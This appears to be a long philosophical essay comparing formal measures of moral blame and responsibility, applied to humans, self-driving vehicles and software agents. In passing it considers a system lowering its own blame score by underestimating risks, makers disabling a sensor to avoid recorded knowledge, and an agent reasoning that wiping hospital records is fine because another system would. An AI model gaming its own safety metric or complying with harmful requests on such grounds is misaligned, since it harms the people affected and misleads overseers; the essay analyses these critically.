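Hartford thinks that sacrifice and effort matter only as evidence of a person's concern for others. If you promise to attend a friend's piano recital but stay at home on an ordinary evening, you show too little concern for your friend. If a snowstorm delays the trains, somebody who cared enough might also have stayed at home. You are less blameworthy because your absence is weaker evidence that you don't care.

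A person can have enough concern for others without having unlimited concern. Hartford borrows the philosopher Gideon Rosen's distinction between basic decency and full moral decency. A fully decent person always does what she knows to be right, no matter what she must give up. A person with basic decency may care properly about others and still be unwilling to die for them, and Bob could be such a person.

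On this account, difficulty can also increase blame. Hartford imagines a wife who rents a car and drives halfway across the country to have an affair, even though she is afraid of driving. The trouble she takes makes the betrayal worse. As in the earlier poisoning example, the formula does not count this extra trouble.

How much concern is enough depends on the relationship. In the film *Force Majeure*, Tomas runs away from an avalanche and leaves his wife, Ebba, to protect their two young children. The snow misses them, but Ebba resents what he did, and Hartford thinks she has grounds to. Ebba would have no similar complaint against a waiter who ran. Hartford also mentions the police officer who waited outside during a school shooting in Florida and the captain who left the *Costa Concordia* in a lifeboat while many people were still on board. Tomas, the officer and the captain would all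 have had to risk their lives to help, but many of us don't think that excuses them.

Suppose that staying would have cost either Tomas or the waiter 50, and that N is 60. Both get a mitigation factor of 1/6, even though Tomas owed the children more. If N is 500 for Tomas, his factor is 0.9. Roles are therefore a reason to vary N that doesn't depend on which costs are on the list. A larger N would mean that the agent owes more to the people at risk.

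If difficulty matters mainly as evidence of an agent's concern, it should matter less to anyone who can observe that concern directly. Hartford accepts this for an omniscient observer, though she thinks difficulty may create concern as well as reveal it. For example, a husband who nurses his wife through a long illness may come to love her in a way he otherwise could not. Engineers who write a vehicle's cost function are closer to this observer than a driver's friends are. They know how many minutes of delay the function allows to prevent an injury, so they needn't infer this from whether the vehicle braked. With a policy learned from examples, there may be no such figure to look up, and the engineers would have to see how the vehicle behaves when caution requires a large sacrifice.

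### Difficulty from the agent's own faults

A lack of concern can itself make the right act difficult. Suppose it is a fine evening, but you find supporting your friends such a chore that showing enthusiasm at the recital would exhaust you. Hartford says this difficulty would hardly reduce your blame, because difficulty mitigates blame only when it comes from something other than the faulty concern. Your boredom therefore cannot excuse you, although Marcia's depression can partly excuse her.

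The formula wrongly reduces a man's blame for letting someone drown if he hates that person. When throwing a rope to Tom costs 1 and N is 101, a man who doesn't throw it has a degree of blame of about 0.99. If the man hates Tom, and saving him would also bring the man 60 units of misery, the degree falls to (101 − 61)/101, or about 0.40. The conditions on action-cost variables don't rule this out, because the misery is a real loss of utility and only adds to the cost.

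One way to fix this would be to calculate what the action would cost someone who cared adequately about the people affected. That calculation would leave out the misery but still count the danger of falling in. It requires a moral standard that the agent's own utilities can't supply. This standard matters even more for a machine, because its makers choose its utilities. If a vehicle's makers attach an enormous penalty to late arrival, stopping becomes very costly according to its utilities, and it would be absurd for this to excuse either the vehicle or its makers.

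People whose circumstances produced their faulty attitude are harder to judge. Hartford describes Felix, an otherwise kind man in nineteenth-century England, and Sammy, a man in contemporary America. Both believe that gay people are immoral and deserve punishment, and they would find it equally hard to think otherwise. Felix has absorbed what everyone around him believes, whereas Sammy knows the case for gay rights but is too contemptuous to consider it. Hartford thinks that only Felix's difficulty reduces blame.

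Critics could reply that Felix is a bad person, even if he became one through bad luck. To answer them, Hartford adds the case of Oscar, who shares Felix's belief and is himself attracted to men. Oscar secretly undergoes excruciating treatments and thinks he would deserve punishment if anyone found out. He plainly has no malice towards gay people, so we can't infer from the belief alone how much malice somebody has.

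A vehicle that learns its policy from records of human driving is more like Felix than Sammy, since its preferences come from its training. But that could excuse only the vehicle, not the people who chose the records and tested the result, because their own preferences didn't come from those records.

### A discount or a limit

In October 2011, a van ran over a two-year-old girl in the Chinese city of Foshan. Eighteen people passed her before a stranger moved her to the side of the road and told her mother. The girl, whom the Chinese media called Little Yueyue, later died in hospital. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) uses her death to introduce a different formal treatment of cost.

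Many people in China blamed the passers-by, but others worried about what happens to those who help. After a similar death in 2017, someone wrote on the social network Weibo that the hospital would make a helper pay the bill and the victim's relatives would beat him. In an earlier case in Nanjing, a young man took an injured woman to hospital and waited while doctors examined her. She and her relatives sued him, and a court ordered him to pay 40% of her medical costs, partly because it thought an innocent man would have left sooner.

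Cao and Naumov consider an agent blameable for an outcome at cost s if the outcome happened and the agent had an action, costing at most s, that was guaranteed to prevent it. An agent blameable at one value of s is also blameable at every higher value, so the lower the minimum value at which an agent is blameable, the worse the agent looks. To decide whom to blame, we can set s to the largest cost that morality could require an agent to bear and blame only those who could have guaranteed prevention within that limit.

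The simplified model has three passers-by. Helping costs 1,000 yuan towards the girl's medical bill, and ignoring her costs nothing. Help from either of the first two would save her, but the third arrives too late. If all three ignore her and she dies, the first two are each blameable at any cost limit of 1,000 yuan or more, while the third is not blameable at any limit.

The discount also gives the third person 0, since δ is 0. For the first person, suppose he is sure that nobody else will help, each yuan is worth one unit of utility, and N is 25,000. The following table also applies a limit of 4,000 yuan and varies the cost and the chance that his help would work.

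| Cost of helping | Chance that help saves her | Degree under the discount | Blameable under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yuan | 1 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 5,000 yuan | 1 | 0.80 | No |
| 20,000 yuan | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| 1,000 yuan | 0.9 | 0.86 | No |

The limit fits the argument from duty, under which people deserve no blame for declining a sacrifice they didn't owe. The discount fits the arguments from difficulty and concern, because difficulty and concern both come in degrees. The previous section suggested letting N act as a cut-off, which would combine the limit with the discount.

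The last row shows a weakness in the limit. If help might have failed, nothing the passer-by could do would have guaranteed the girl's survival, so he escapes blame however little helping would have cost. Hardly any manoeuvre on a road is certain to prevent an injury, so almost every careless driver could also escape blame under this definition. Requiring only a high probability of success would fix this, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

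The two treatments also measure cost against different baselines. Cao and Naumov use the whole cost of the preventive action, which they call absolute sacrifice. The discount uses relative sacrifice, the extra cost compared with what the agent actually did. Cao and Naumov imagine that the first passer-by is on his way to buy a 1,000-yuan wheelchair for his ill child. Helping the girl instead would cost him no more than the wheelchair, so his relative sacrifice is zero. The discount therefore gives him a degree of 1 for walking past her, but gives 0.96 to someone who walks past and keeps the money.

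Cao and Naumov conclude that absolute sacrifice is probably the better measure in this case. But the discount gives an odd answer only because the calculation includes the father's money and leaves out his child. If going without the wheelchair counts as a loss of 3,000, helping costs 3,000 more than buying it, and his degree of blame falls to 0.88.

When judging blame for cutting corners on safety, they prefer to measure relative sacrifice, the extra cost of preventing the harm, rather than the absolute cost. Suppose a bus company spends 100,000 yuan on maintenance and could have prevented a crash by spending another 1,000. The relative sacrifice is 1,000 yuan. The absolute cost is 101,000 yuan, which might exceed a reasonable limit even though the missing repair was cheap.

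Absolute sacrifice has one advantage for a vehicle. At the second crossing in the previous section, a vehicle that slowed scored 0.0047 and one that kept its speed scored only 0.0017, even though slowing was safer. If the mitigation factor uses the whole cost of stopping in both cases, slowing scores 0.008 × 2/12, or about 0.0013, and keeping speed still scores 0.0017. Each alternative then has the same mitigation factor whatever the vehicle did, so a riskier action can never score lower than a safer one. The disadvantage is that a vehicle that has already slowed gets as much allowance for not stopping as one that kept its speed, although stopping would now cost it only half as much.

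*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) also uses a limit. It gives each action a cost of sacrifice and each agent a limit on acceptable sacrifice, and its example is a game between two cars. A utilitarian could count sacrifice in civilian casualties. Someone with absolute moral rules could give every forbidden action an infinite cost, so it is never within the limit. The discount can't express such a rule, because N would have to be greater than infinity.

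A limit on cost has to depend on the harm at stake. Spending 4,000 yuan might be reasonable to save a child's life but far too much to prevent a sprained ankle. The Hand formula in American negligence law accounts for this by comparing the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

### Whose cost counts when the agent is a machine

None of the reasons for excusing Bob applies to a vehicle that could stop at a blind crossing. By stopping, the vehicle gives up nothing of its own, unless it has interests that nobody has yet shown it to have. It has no duty whose limits could protect it from blame, it doesn't find stopping hard, and driving on reflects its programming rather than its character. Yet the formula treats a passenger's delay in the same way as Bob's death if the modeller marks both as action costs.

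*When Does 'Can' imply 'Ought'?* examines the principle that if you can fulfil important interests without too high a cost, you have a duty to do so. It argues that we must consider costs relative to the recipient and to ideals, as well as to the agent. A machine bears no costs itself, but costs to other people can still give it a reason not to act.

Delay to a passenger is one such reason. A minute's delay could justify driving faster than usual if the passenger is bleeding heavily on the way to hospital, but very little if she is on her way to lunch. The delay helps to determine whether the action was wrong. If it was, the delay does not also excuse the vehicle, because acting rightly wasn't hard for it.

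Danger to the passenger is more complicated. Suppose the vehicle can avoid a pedestrian only by driving into a wall and killing its passenger. Bob could refuse to die because the life was his own, and perhaps a vehicle acting on the passenger's behalf can refuse for her. Her claim to protection still seems weaker than Bob's because her journey endangers the pedestrian, whereas Bob did not put Tom in danger. This is particularly so if the vehicle was going too fast for her convenience. Her claim is weaker still if she had no say in how the vehicle drove and the manufacturer is using her safety to defend its own choice.

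Damage to the vehicle is a loss to its owner. A human driver who instinctively swerves away from a parked car and into a cyclist might have some excuse, because reflexes are hard to suppress. An engineer who decides months in advance that the vehicle should protect its paintwork has no such excuse. The repair bill might justify accepting a tiny risk of a minor injury, but not much more. Cao and Naumov mention car engineers who have to weigh better safety equipment against its higher cost. That choice is also best understood as a question of justification, since the engineers don't make the sacrifice themselves.

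Lost revenue usually does neither. If the operator compensates a customer for a late delivery, counting both the customer's delay and the payment counts one burden twice. Other losses result from the operator's own arrangements, and these resemble the effort that an uncaring friend has to make. Suppose stopping at the first crossing costs 10 units, but 7 of them are a late fee that the operator wrote into a contract and that only a full stop triggers. Leaving out the fee reduces the cost of stopping to 3. With N still at 12, the degree of blame for slowing rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015 × 11/12, or about 0.0014. Lost revenue can matter more if it would end a service that people need, but the loss that counts is then the loss to those people.

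Keeping justifying costs separate from excusing costs would be better than combining them into one mitigation factor. When a vehicle chooses an action, the relevant costs are those that could justify the action, whoever bears them. When an investigator judges an engineer or a safety operator, that person's own exhaustion, fear or danger can also matter. A safety operator who failed to brake after fourteen hours at work may deserve less blame, but whoever set the shift can't use the operator's tiredness as a defence.

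### How people blame an AI system and its user

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people divide blame between an AI system and its user. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

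In the second experiment, each participant read one of three versions of the story.

| Who chose the goal | Who chose the hacking | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User | AI | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI | AI | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The paper reports recruiting 159 people, but its final groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162. This discrepancy is unlikely to matter when the differences in blame are so large. Blame shifted to the AI when it chose the harmful method, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

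Carro and Lagnado did not vary how much it would have cost to make the money lawfully, so their results don't show whether people accept cost as an excuse for a machine. The closest evidence they review is a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people blamed robots more than humans for not making the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. One possible reason is that people allow for how hard it is for a human to sacrifice one person to save several, but don't do so for a robot. However, studies in other settings have had mixed results on whether machines get more blame than people. In a farming scenario, for example, people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same decision.

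Carro and Lagnado also tested a version of their story that included the AI's developer. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, and the user to be less of a cause than when the developer was absent. Their ratings of the AI as a cause did not fall. If the developer is also to blame, the burden to consider is that of building a system that refused to hack the accounts, which neither the AI nor its user would have borne.

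## Whose probabilities count, and harm that would have happened anyway

Cost can only reduce the blame that comes from the probability difference, δ. If δ is 0, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0 whatever the alternatives would have cost. An agent could get a low δ because it failed to notice a danger, or because somebody else was ready to do the same harm. In both situations the low score is sometimes hard to accept.

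### The driver, the doctor and the syringe

The formula works with any probabilities, so someone has to decide whose to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two cases in which the agent's own probabilities would be a poor choice. In one, a man drinks several bottles of beer, drives, and runs over a pedestrian. He may well have believed that an accident was unlikely. In the other, a doctor honestly believes that a drug has no harmful side effects. The literature he received warned about patients with a particular heart condition, but he was too lazy to read it. A patient with that condition takes the drug and dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think we should use the probabilities the doctor would have had if he had read the warning.

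Using the objective chances instead, meaning how likely the outcome really was under each action, can excuse a murderer. *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers, 2019) describes a man who injects a hospital patient he dislikes with a drug he knows the patient is allergic to. The patient dies of the reaction. The man did not know that the patient was also about to die of a rare disease. Beckers uses the case to criticise definitions of causation, but it is also a problem for objective chances, because the patient would have died either way and so δ is 0.

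The table compares the three sources of probabilities, using invented figures for the driver and the doctors. The second doctor has read everything available and prescribes a drug whose danger nobody has yet discovered.

| Case | δ from the agent's own beliefs | δ from what it ought to have believed | δ from objective chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Doctor who ignored the warning | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
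| Doctor with an undiscovered danger | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Man with the syringe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Using the probabilities the agent ought to have believed gives a sensible answer in every row. It works less well for Dorfman, the poisoner whose chemist was notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. If a reasonable person would have thought there was an even chance that the powder was sugar, δ is only 0.5, and Dorfman benefits from having trusted the chemist too much. One could fix this by using the agent's own beliefs whenever they give a higher degree of blame, since it seems fair to hold people responsible for the dangers they saw as well as those they should have seen.

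Legal and quasi-legal schemes often separate these two standards. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two models of responsibility: culpability, which requires actual knowledge of the facts, and negligence, which requires only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. Dorfman fails the culpability standard, and the lazy doctor fails the negligence standard.

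*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticizes existing frameworks for ignoring what agents should be expected to know. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can take this into account, but they give no method for determining it. They concede that people would disagree widely about the probabilities a "reasonable" person would assign, and suggest considering a set of probability distributions instead of one. If competent doctors could have put the risk from the drug anywhere between 0.02 and 0.15, the lazy doctor's degree of blame would range between the same limits (assuming that a safe drug was available at no extra cost). This range represents the disagreement more accurately than a single figure would, but someone still has to decide which doctors count as competent.

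### A machine's estimates

Engineers can read a vehicle's estimates from its logs, so its "own beliefs" are easier to establish than a doctor's. But those estimates may be miscalibrated, meaning they don't match how often the events happen. For example, a vehicle may estimate a 0.001 risk of injury at crossings where the true figure is 0.010.

If the vehicle underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, all its degrees of blameworthiness fall by a factor of ten and their order doesn't change. It will still pick the right action if it only compares the blame for different actions at one crossing. The error matters when the vehicle weighs blame against something else, such as the value of arriving on time, or when its makers have set a maximum level of blame.

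Omitting a hazard can do more damage. In the earlier example of the blind crossing, most of the risk came from people a slower vehicle would avoid hitting. Suppose the designers left these people out, perhaps because they never considered pedestrians stepping out between parked vans. With N still at 12, and extra costs of 2 for slowing and 10 for stopping, the scores change as follows.

| Action | Injury probability without the hazard | Degree | Injury probability with the hazard | Degree |
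|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.002 | 0.00025 | 0.010 | 0.0067 |
| Slow | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Stop | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Keeping speed scores half as much as slowing when the figures omit the hazard, but about thirteen times as much when they include it. A vehicle that judged itself by its own incomplete model would therefore find nothing wrong with keeping speed, even though that action puts the most people in danger.

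What the vehicle "ought to have believed" could then mean what competent developers would have predicted from the tests and accident records available before its release. This standard rises with experience. If a year of driving shows that people often step out between vans, it would be unfair to judge the first day of service by that knowledge, but the makers should use it from then on. A hazard that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed is like the undiscovered danger of the second doctor's drug, and nobody is to blame for missing it.

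Outside figures are especially important when engineers train a system to keep its own blame low. If δ comes from the system's own estimates, the system can lower its blame score by making those estimates smaller. The engineers should therefore take the probabilities used for scoring from a source the system can't influence.

### Not looking

An agent could also keep its estimates low by avoiding information. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, hold that an agent is blamable for an outcome only if it happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. In their example, a self-driving truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction. The driver of a car could avoid the truck by slowing down or accelerating, depending on the truck's speed, but she can't tell what that speed is. She slows down and they collide. Accelerating would have worked, but she didn't know that,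 so she is not blamable. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio would be blamable for the same mistake.

This seems right for the driver. But under the same definition, a manufacturer could make its cars blameless by leaving out the radio. The probability difference, δ, has the same problem if we calculate it from the car's own estimates. If a car has no radio and assigns equal probability to both speeds, its δ is 0 whichever option it chooses, while a car that has the truck's speed and chooses wrongly has a δ of 1.

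When ignorance is the agent's own fault, philosophers' standard reply is to trace it back to an earlier choice. According to *Involuntary Consent*, people who think that only voluntary acts deserve blame use this reply to explain why culpable ignorance doesn't excuse. On this view, the lazy doctor is to blame for not reading the literature, and the blame for the death derives from that.

The formula can handle tracing if the modeller includes finding out as one of the actions. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing has a camera that would show exactly who is around the corner, and using it costs 0.1. A vehicle that looks can slow or stop only when it needs to. Its probability of causing an injury is 0.0005, as if it always stopped, but its expected cost is only

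0.1 + 0.008 × 2 + 0.0015 × 10 = 0.131.

For a vehicle that keeps its speed without looking, the degree of blame is therefore 0.0095 × 11.869/12, or about 0.0094, up from 0.0067 without the camera. Having the option to look raises the blame for not looking, because the vehicle could have avoided nearly all the risk at little cost.

The degree is still far lower than the 10/12, or about 0.83, for a vehicle that looked, saw someone it could save by slowing, and drove on anyway. The difference seems reasonable if the first vehicle was merely careless, but it is harder to defend if the makers disabled the camera so that the vehicle would never record seeing anyone.

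Tracing gives the doctor a much lower score than judging him by what he should have known. Suppose one patient in fifty has the heart condition, the drug kills a tenth of those patients, a safe drug is available at no extra cost, reading the literature costs 1, and N is 100. His decision not to read raised a typical patient's risk of death by 1/50 × 0.10 = 0.002, so his degree of blame for that decision is about 0.002. If we instead judge the prescription using the probabilities he should have had, his degree of blame is 0.10, fifty times as high for the same laziness. Someone investigating a single death would probably want the higher figure, while a hospital deciding how strictly to require doctors to read warnings might prefer the lower one.

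Even with tracing, we need a standard of reasonable belief. A doctor who was certain that the literature contained nothing new saw no benefit in reading it, so δ for the earlier decision is also 0 by his own probabilities. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, mentions a doctor who doesn't check a patient's allergies and a teacher who doesn't count heads properly on a beach trip and leaves a pupil behind as the tide comes in. We blame them even if it never occurred to them that there was something to find out, because it should have.

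### Jones, Black and the army

Better information doesn't help when the harm really would have happened anyway. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Frankfurt's case, Black wants Smith dead and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink without encouragement, and Smith dies.

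The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because if we hold fixed the fact that Black did not step in, Smith would have survived without it. The degree of blameworthiness depends on what Jones believed. Let q be the probability he gave to Black's being willing and able to make him shoot. If Jones poisons Smith, Smith is certain to die, and otherwise he dies with probability q. With no difference in cost,

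degree of blameworthiness = 1 − q.

In many versions of the story Jones doesn't know about Black, so q is 0 and his degree is 1. The measure therefore works in the usual case. But if Jones thinks there is a 90% chance that Black would succeed, his degree falls to 0.1, and if he is certain of it, to 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. In their example, Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable that Jones's degree of blame for Smith's victory is 0. They add that nobody could really be certain of this, so in practice some blame remains.

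The election example makes the result look better than it is, because voting is normally innocent, unlike poisoning somebody, and a vote that can't change anything is even more innocent. The point about certainty doesn't help much, because a tiny doubt leaves only a tiny amount of blame. If q is 0.99, a deliberate poisoner gets a degree of blame of 0.01, about the same as Bob got for refusing to die for Tom.

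### Two assassins

Another case, from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, involves no manipulator. Two assassins shoot at the same moment, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Either alone would have been fatal. If each assassin was certain that the other would shoot and hit, each has a δ of 0, and neither is to blame for the death.

Doubt about the partner leads to a strange ranking. Suppose each assassin has a probability h of hitting and thinks the other has the same probability, independently of his own. Shooting raises the victim's chance of dying from h to 1 − (1 − h)², so

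δ = h(1 − h).

Two bunglers who each hit half the time have a degree of blame of 0.25 each, while two professionals who each hit 99% of the time have 0.0099 each. If one bungler replaces the other with a professional, his own degree of blame falls from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, even though his own accuracy hasn't changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention does not make up for this when an assassin is certain of his partner, though they say that even a Jones who is certain of Black still intends to kill Smith. To apply the test, we ask what the assassin would have done if his shot had made no difference to whether the victim died. He already thinks it makes no difference, and he shoots anyway, so by the test he did not intend to affect the death. On their definitions, he neither intended to kill the victim nor is blameworthy for doing so.

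Beckers considers it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible in cases like this, and points out that nobody in a firing squad of ten highly trained shooters would be responsible either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls the absence of a responsible person a responsibility gap. Its example is two factories that can each dump a pollutant into a river. If either load would kill the fish and both factories dump, neither could have saved the fish by holding back. We could treat the two factories, or the two assassins, as a group that could have acted differently, but we would still have to judge each member's responsibility.

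One can defend the score of 0. If an assassin wanted the victim to live, holding his fire would achieve nothing, and a measure of how much difference an action makes should reflect that. But such a measure doesn't cover everything we blame people for. Most of us think the assassin wrongs the victim by shooting, even if his partner would have killed the victim anyway.

### Minimising the probability of causing harm

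Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, instead hold an agent responsible for an outcome if it acted autonomously, its action was a cause of the outcome, and a reasonable alternative would have given it a better chance of *not being a cause*. They call this chance the action's avoidance potential. In the 2009 paper, they measure it by counting the ways the other agents might act in which the agent is not a cause. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they express the idea in terms of probability.

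For causation they use the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In their example, three walkers together lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary for the rescue, but each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the trunk and could not have done so without him. All three therefore count as causes of the rescue.

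Each assassin's shot passes the test too, since it was sufficient for the death by itself. An assassin who shoots and is sure to hit has a probability of 1 of causing the death, and one who holds his fire has a probability of 0. Each is therefore responsible, however certain he is about the other. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the avoidance potential as roughly the probability that the *outcome* doesn't result. That would bring it close to their own measure, but it would also lose this answer.)

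The alternative must also be "eligible", in Braham and van Hees's term. For example, a carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, then uses it in a bank robbery in which innocent people get hurt. The driver contributed to the robbery and could have refused, but refusing was not an eligible option because it would be unreasonable to demand that he die. Eligibility acts as a cutoff on cost, since an option either counts fully or not at all. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave the question of which options are eligible to other theories.

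Under their rule, sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm. Suppose two friends arrange to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at Grand Central Station or Café Central. They guess differently and miss each other. Neither had an option that made this less likely, so neither is responsible for it. This seems right, and the probability difference gives the same answer.

It is less clear that the rule works for Frankfurt's case, although Braham and van Hees say in the published version of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012) that it does. They represent what people do as strategies, and Black's strategy is to step in only if Jones fails to act. Beckers objects that this strategy then counts as a cause of Smith's death even though Black did nothing. Braham and van Hees admit a similar problem in the 2009 version, with an assassin who plans to shoot only if his colleague hasn't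 already poisoned the victim.

### When the two rules conflict

Reducing the probability of an outcome usually reduces the probability of causing it, but Beckers constructs a case where it doesn't. A bomb has three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 controls switch 2 and assigns a probability of 0.6 to Assassin 1 turning on switch 1.

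| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Working detonators | Explosion? | Is Assassin 2's choice a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On (0.6) | On | Third | Yes | No |
| On (0.6) | Off | First and third | Yes | Yes |
| Off (0.4) | On | Second | Yes | Yes |
| Off (0.4) | Off | None | No | No |

If Assassin 2 turns his switch on, the bomb is certain to explode, but the probability that he causes the explosion is only 0.4. If he leaves it off, the probability of an explosion falls to 0.6, but the probability that he causes it rises to 0.6. He turns his switch on, Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. Under Braham and van Hees's rule, he is not responsible, because he chose the option less likely to make him a cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, δ is 0.4.

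Beckers is surely right that Assassin 2 is responsible. But the example depends on the claim that leaving a switch off can cause an explosion that the third detonator would have produced anyway. Beckers shows that this follows from three definitions of causation, including Halpern's. Someone who finds the claim absurd could conclude that all three definitions are wrong and keep Braham and van Hees's rule. More ordinary examples are hard to find, because omissions can be causes too. A surgeon who refuses to attempt a risky operation still causes the patient's death if the operation would have succeeded.

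Beckers combines the two rules and gives priority to the outcome. On his definition, an agent who does *a* is responsible for an outcome if *a* caused it and the agent believed that some alternative *a′* met one of these conditions:

1. The outcome was less likely under *a′* than under *a*.
2. The outcome was equally likely under both, but *a′* was less likely to cause it.

Assassin 2 is responsible for the explosion under the first condition. An assassin who is certain that his partner will kill the victim is responsible under the second, because holding his fire would have kept him from being a cause of the death, even though it would not have changed the victim's chance of survival.

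The case in which Jones is certain is harder. If he refuses to poison Smith, he will end up shooting him. If we treat the shooting as Black's act, Jones is responsible for the death under the second condition. If we treat it as Jones's own act, he was bound to cause the death either way, and neither condition holds.

### Beckers's degree of responsibility

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for an agent who is not responsible. For anyone else, first find the actions that make the outcome least likely. Among them, choose the one least likely to cause it, and call it *a″*. Then

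d = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a″)] + α × max(0, P(a causes it) − P(a″ causes it)),

where α is a number that fixes how much causing the outcome matters in itself. The first term is the probability difference again. Assassin 2 gets 0.4 for the explosion, because the second term is 0 for him. An assassin who is certain of his partner gets α.

The second term can correct the ranking of the bunglers and the professionals. Each bungler gets 0.25 + 0.5α and each professional gets 0.0099 + 0.99α, so the professionals rank as more responsible when α is above 0.49. But with α that high, the assassin whose shot made no difference also gets more than Assassin 2, who raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Beckers's definition of responsibility puts the outcome first, but the degree of responsibility is a weighted sum, which doesn't preserve that priority.

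He supports the degree with a 2021 study by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. When either of two actions was enough for an outcome, people held an agent who acted typically more responsible than one who acted atypically. When the outcome needed both actions, they held the atypical agent more responsible. Suppose a reliable assassin shoots 95% of the time and a hesitant one 5% of the time, and this time both shoot and hit. If one bullet is enough, the first term is 0.95 for the reliable assassin and 0.05 for the hesitant one. If it takes two bullets, the figures swap. These figures match the study's findings, but the probability difference would match them without the second term, so the study is no evidence for adding α.

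Beckers does not include cost in the degree of responsibility and leaves it to a later account of blame. Bob's degree of responsibility for Tom's death is therefore 1 + α, the highest possible.

Multiplying Beckers's degree by the mitigation factor would not be enough to account for cost, because he compares every action with the safest one, which at the blind crossing is stopping. Leaving aside the α term, keeping speed would then score 0.0095 × 2/12, or about 0.0016. This calculation would ignore the low-cost option of slowing, which gave the score of 0.0067. A version with costs would have to compare each action with all the alternatives, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

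It would also have to handle the case of the negligent doctor. Beckers uses the agent's own probabilities and says in his 2019 talk that he is leaving that case aside. Braham and van Hees assume that agents know everything except what the others will do.

### "If I do not do it, another will"

Suppose a user asks a software agent to wipe a hospital's patient records, and the agent expects that another system will wipe them if it refuses. Or suppose a careful demolition robot has a 0.1 risk of injuring somebody if it takes a job, and a clumsier machine with a 0.3 risk will take the job if the robot refuses. The table shows which choice each rule favours, ignoring costs.

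| Situation | Probability difference | Braham and van Hees | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will certainly wipe the records | Either | Refuse | Refuse |
| Another system will wipe them with probability 0.95 | Refuse (δ = 0.05 for wiping) | Refuse | Refuse |
| The replacement robot is more dangerous | Take the job | Depends on whether refusing is a cause | Take the job |

If blame depends only on the probability difference, the software agent has almost no reason to refuse. A modest reward for obeying could outweigh a δ of 0.05, and if the other system were certain to act, any reward would. Braham and van Hees's rule and Beckers's rule both give the agent a reason to refuse that doesn't weaken as the other system becomes more likely to act.

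That reason holds only if the refusal doesn't count as a cause of what the other system does next. Beckers shows that simply linking NESS causes in a chain can give the wrong answer here. If the first of two assassins doesn't shoot, the second one's bullet hits, so the first assassin's restraint would count as a cause of the death. Beckers therefore also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. The restraint fails this requirement because shooting would also have caused the death, by part of the same route.

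However, the robot's refusal can itself cause harm, because in at least 20% of cases the clumsy machine would injure someone whom the careful robot would have spared. If these injuries count against the robot, Braham and van Hees's rule also favours taking the job, but if we think that another agent's decision breaks the chain of causes, it favours refusing.

Under Beckers's rule, even the smallest difference in risk determines which choice avoids responsibility. If the replacement's risk were 0.1001 instead of 0.3, the robot would still have to take the job to avoid responsibility. People who take part in something harmful often tell themselves that they will do it more gently than whoever would replace them. An artificial agent that followed this rule would need good evidence that it was safer than its replacement.

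The software agent would need equally good evidence that another agent was waiting to wipe the records. If the true probability that somebody else will wipe them is 0.5 and the software agent estimates it at 0.99, its δ for wiping them falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The probability is also unusually easy to misjudge when the other systems are copies of the same agent. If they all follow the same policy, they will refuse whenever it does, so its refusal would be enough to save the records.

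## How bad the outcome is: adding severity and harm

The degree of blameworthiness does not depend on how bad the outcome is. A vehicle that keeps its speed at the blind crossing has a degree of 0.0067 for injuring somebody. With the same probabilities and costs, the degree would still be 0.0067 if the worst possible result were a scratched bumper, or if every collision were fatal.

The same gap appears in the trolley problem. Suppose neither choice costs anything. An agent who leaves the lever alone has a degree of blame of 1 for the deaths of the five people, because pulling it would have saved them. An agent who pulls the lever also has a degree of 1, for the death of the person on the other track. Because the two scores are equal, we can't use them to tell which choice was worse.

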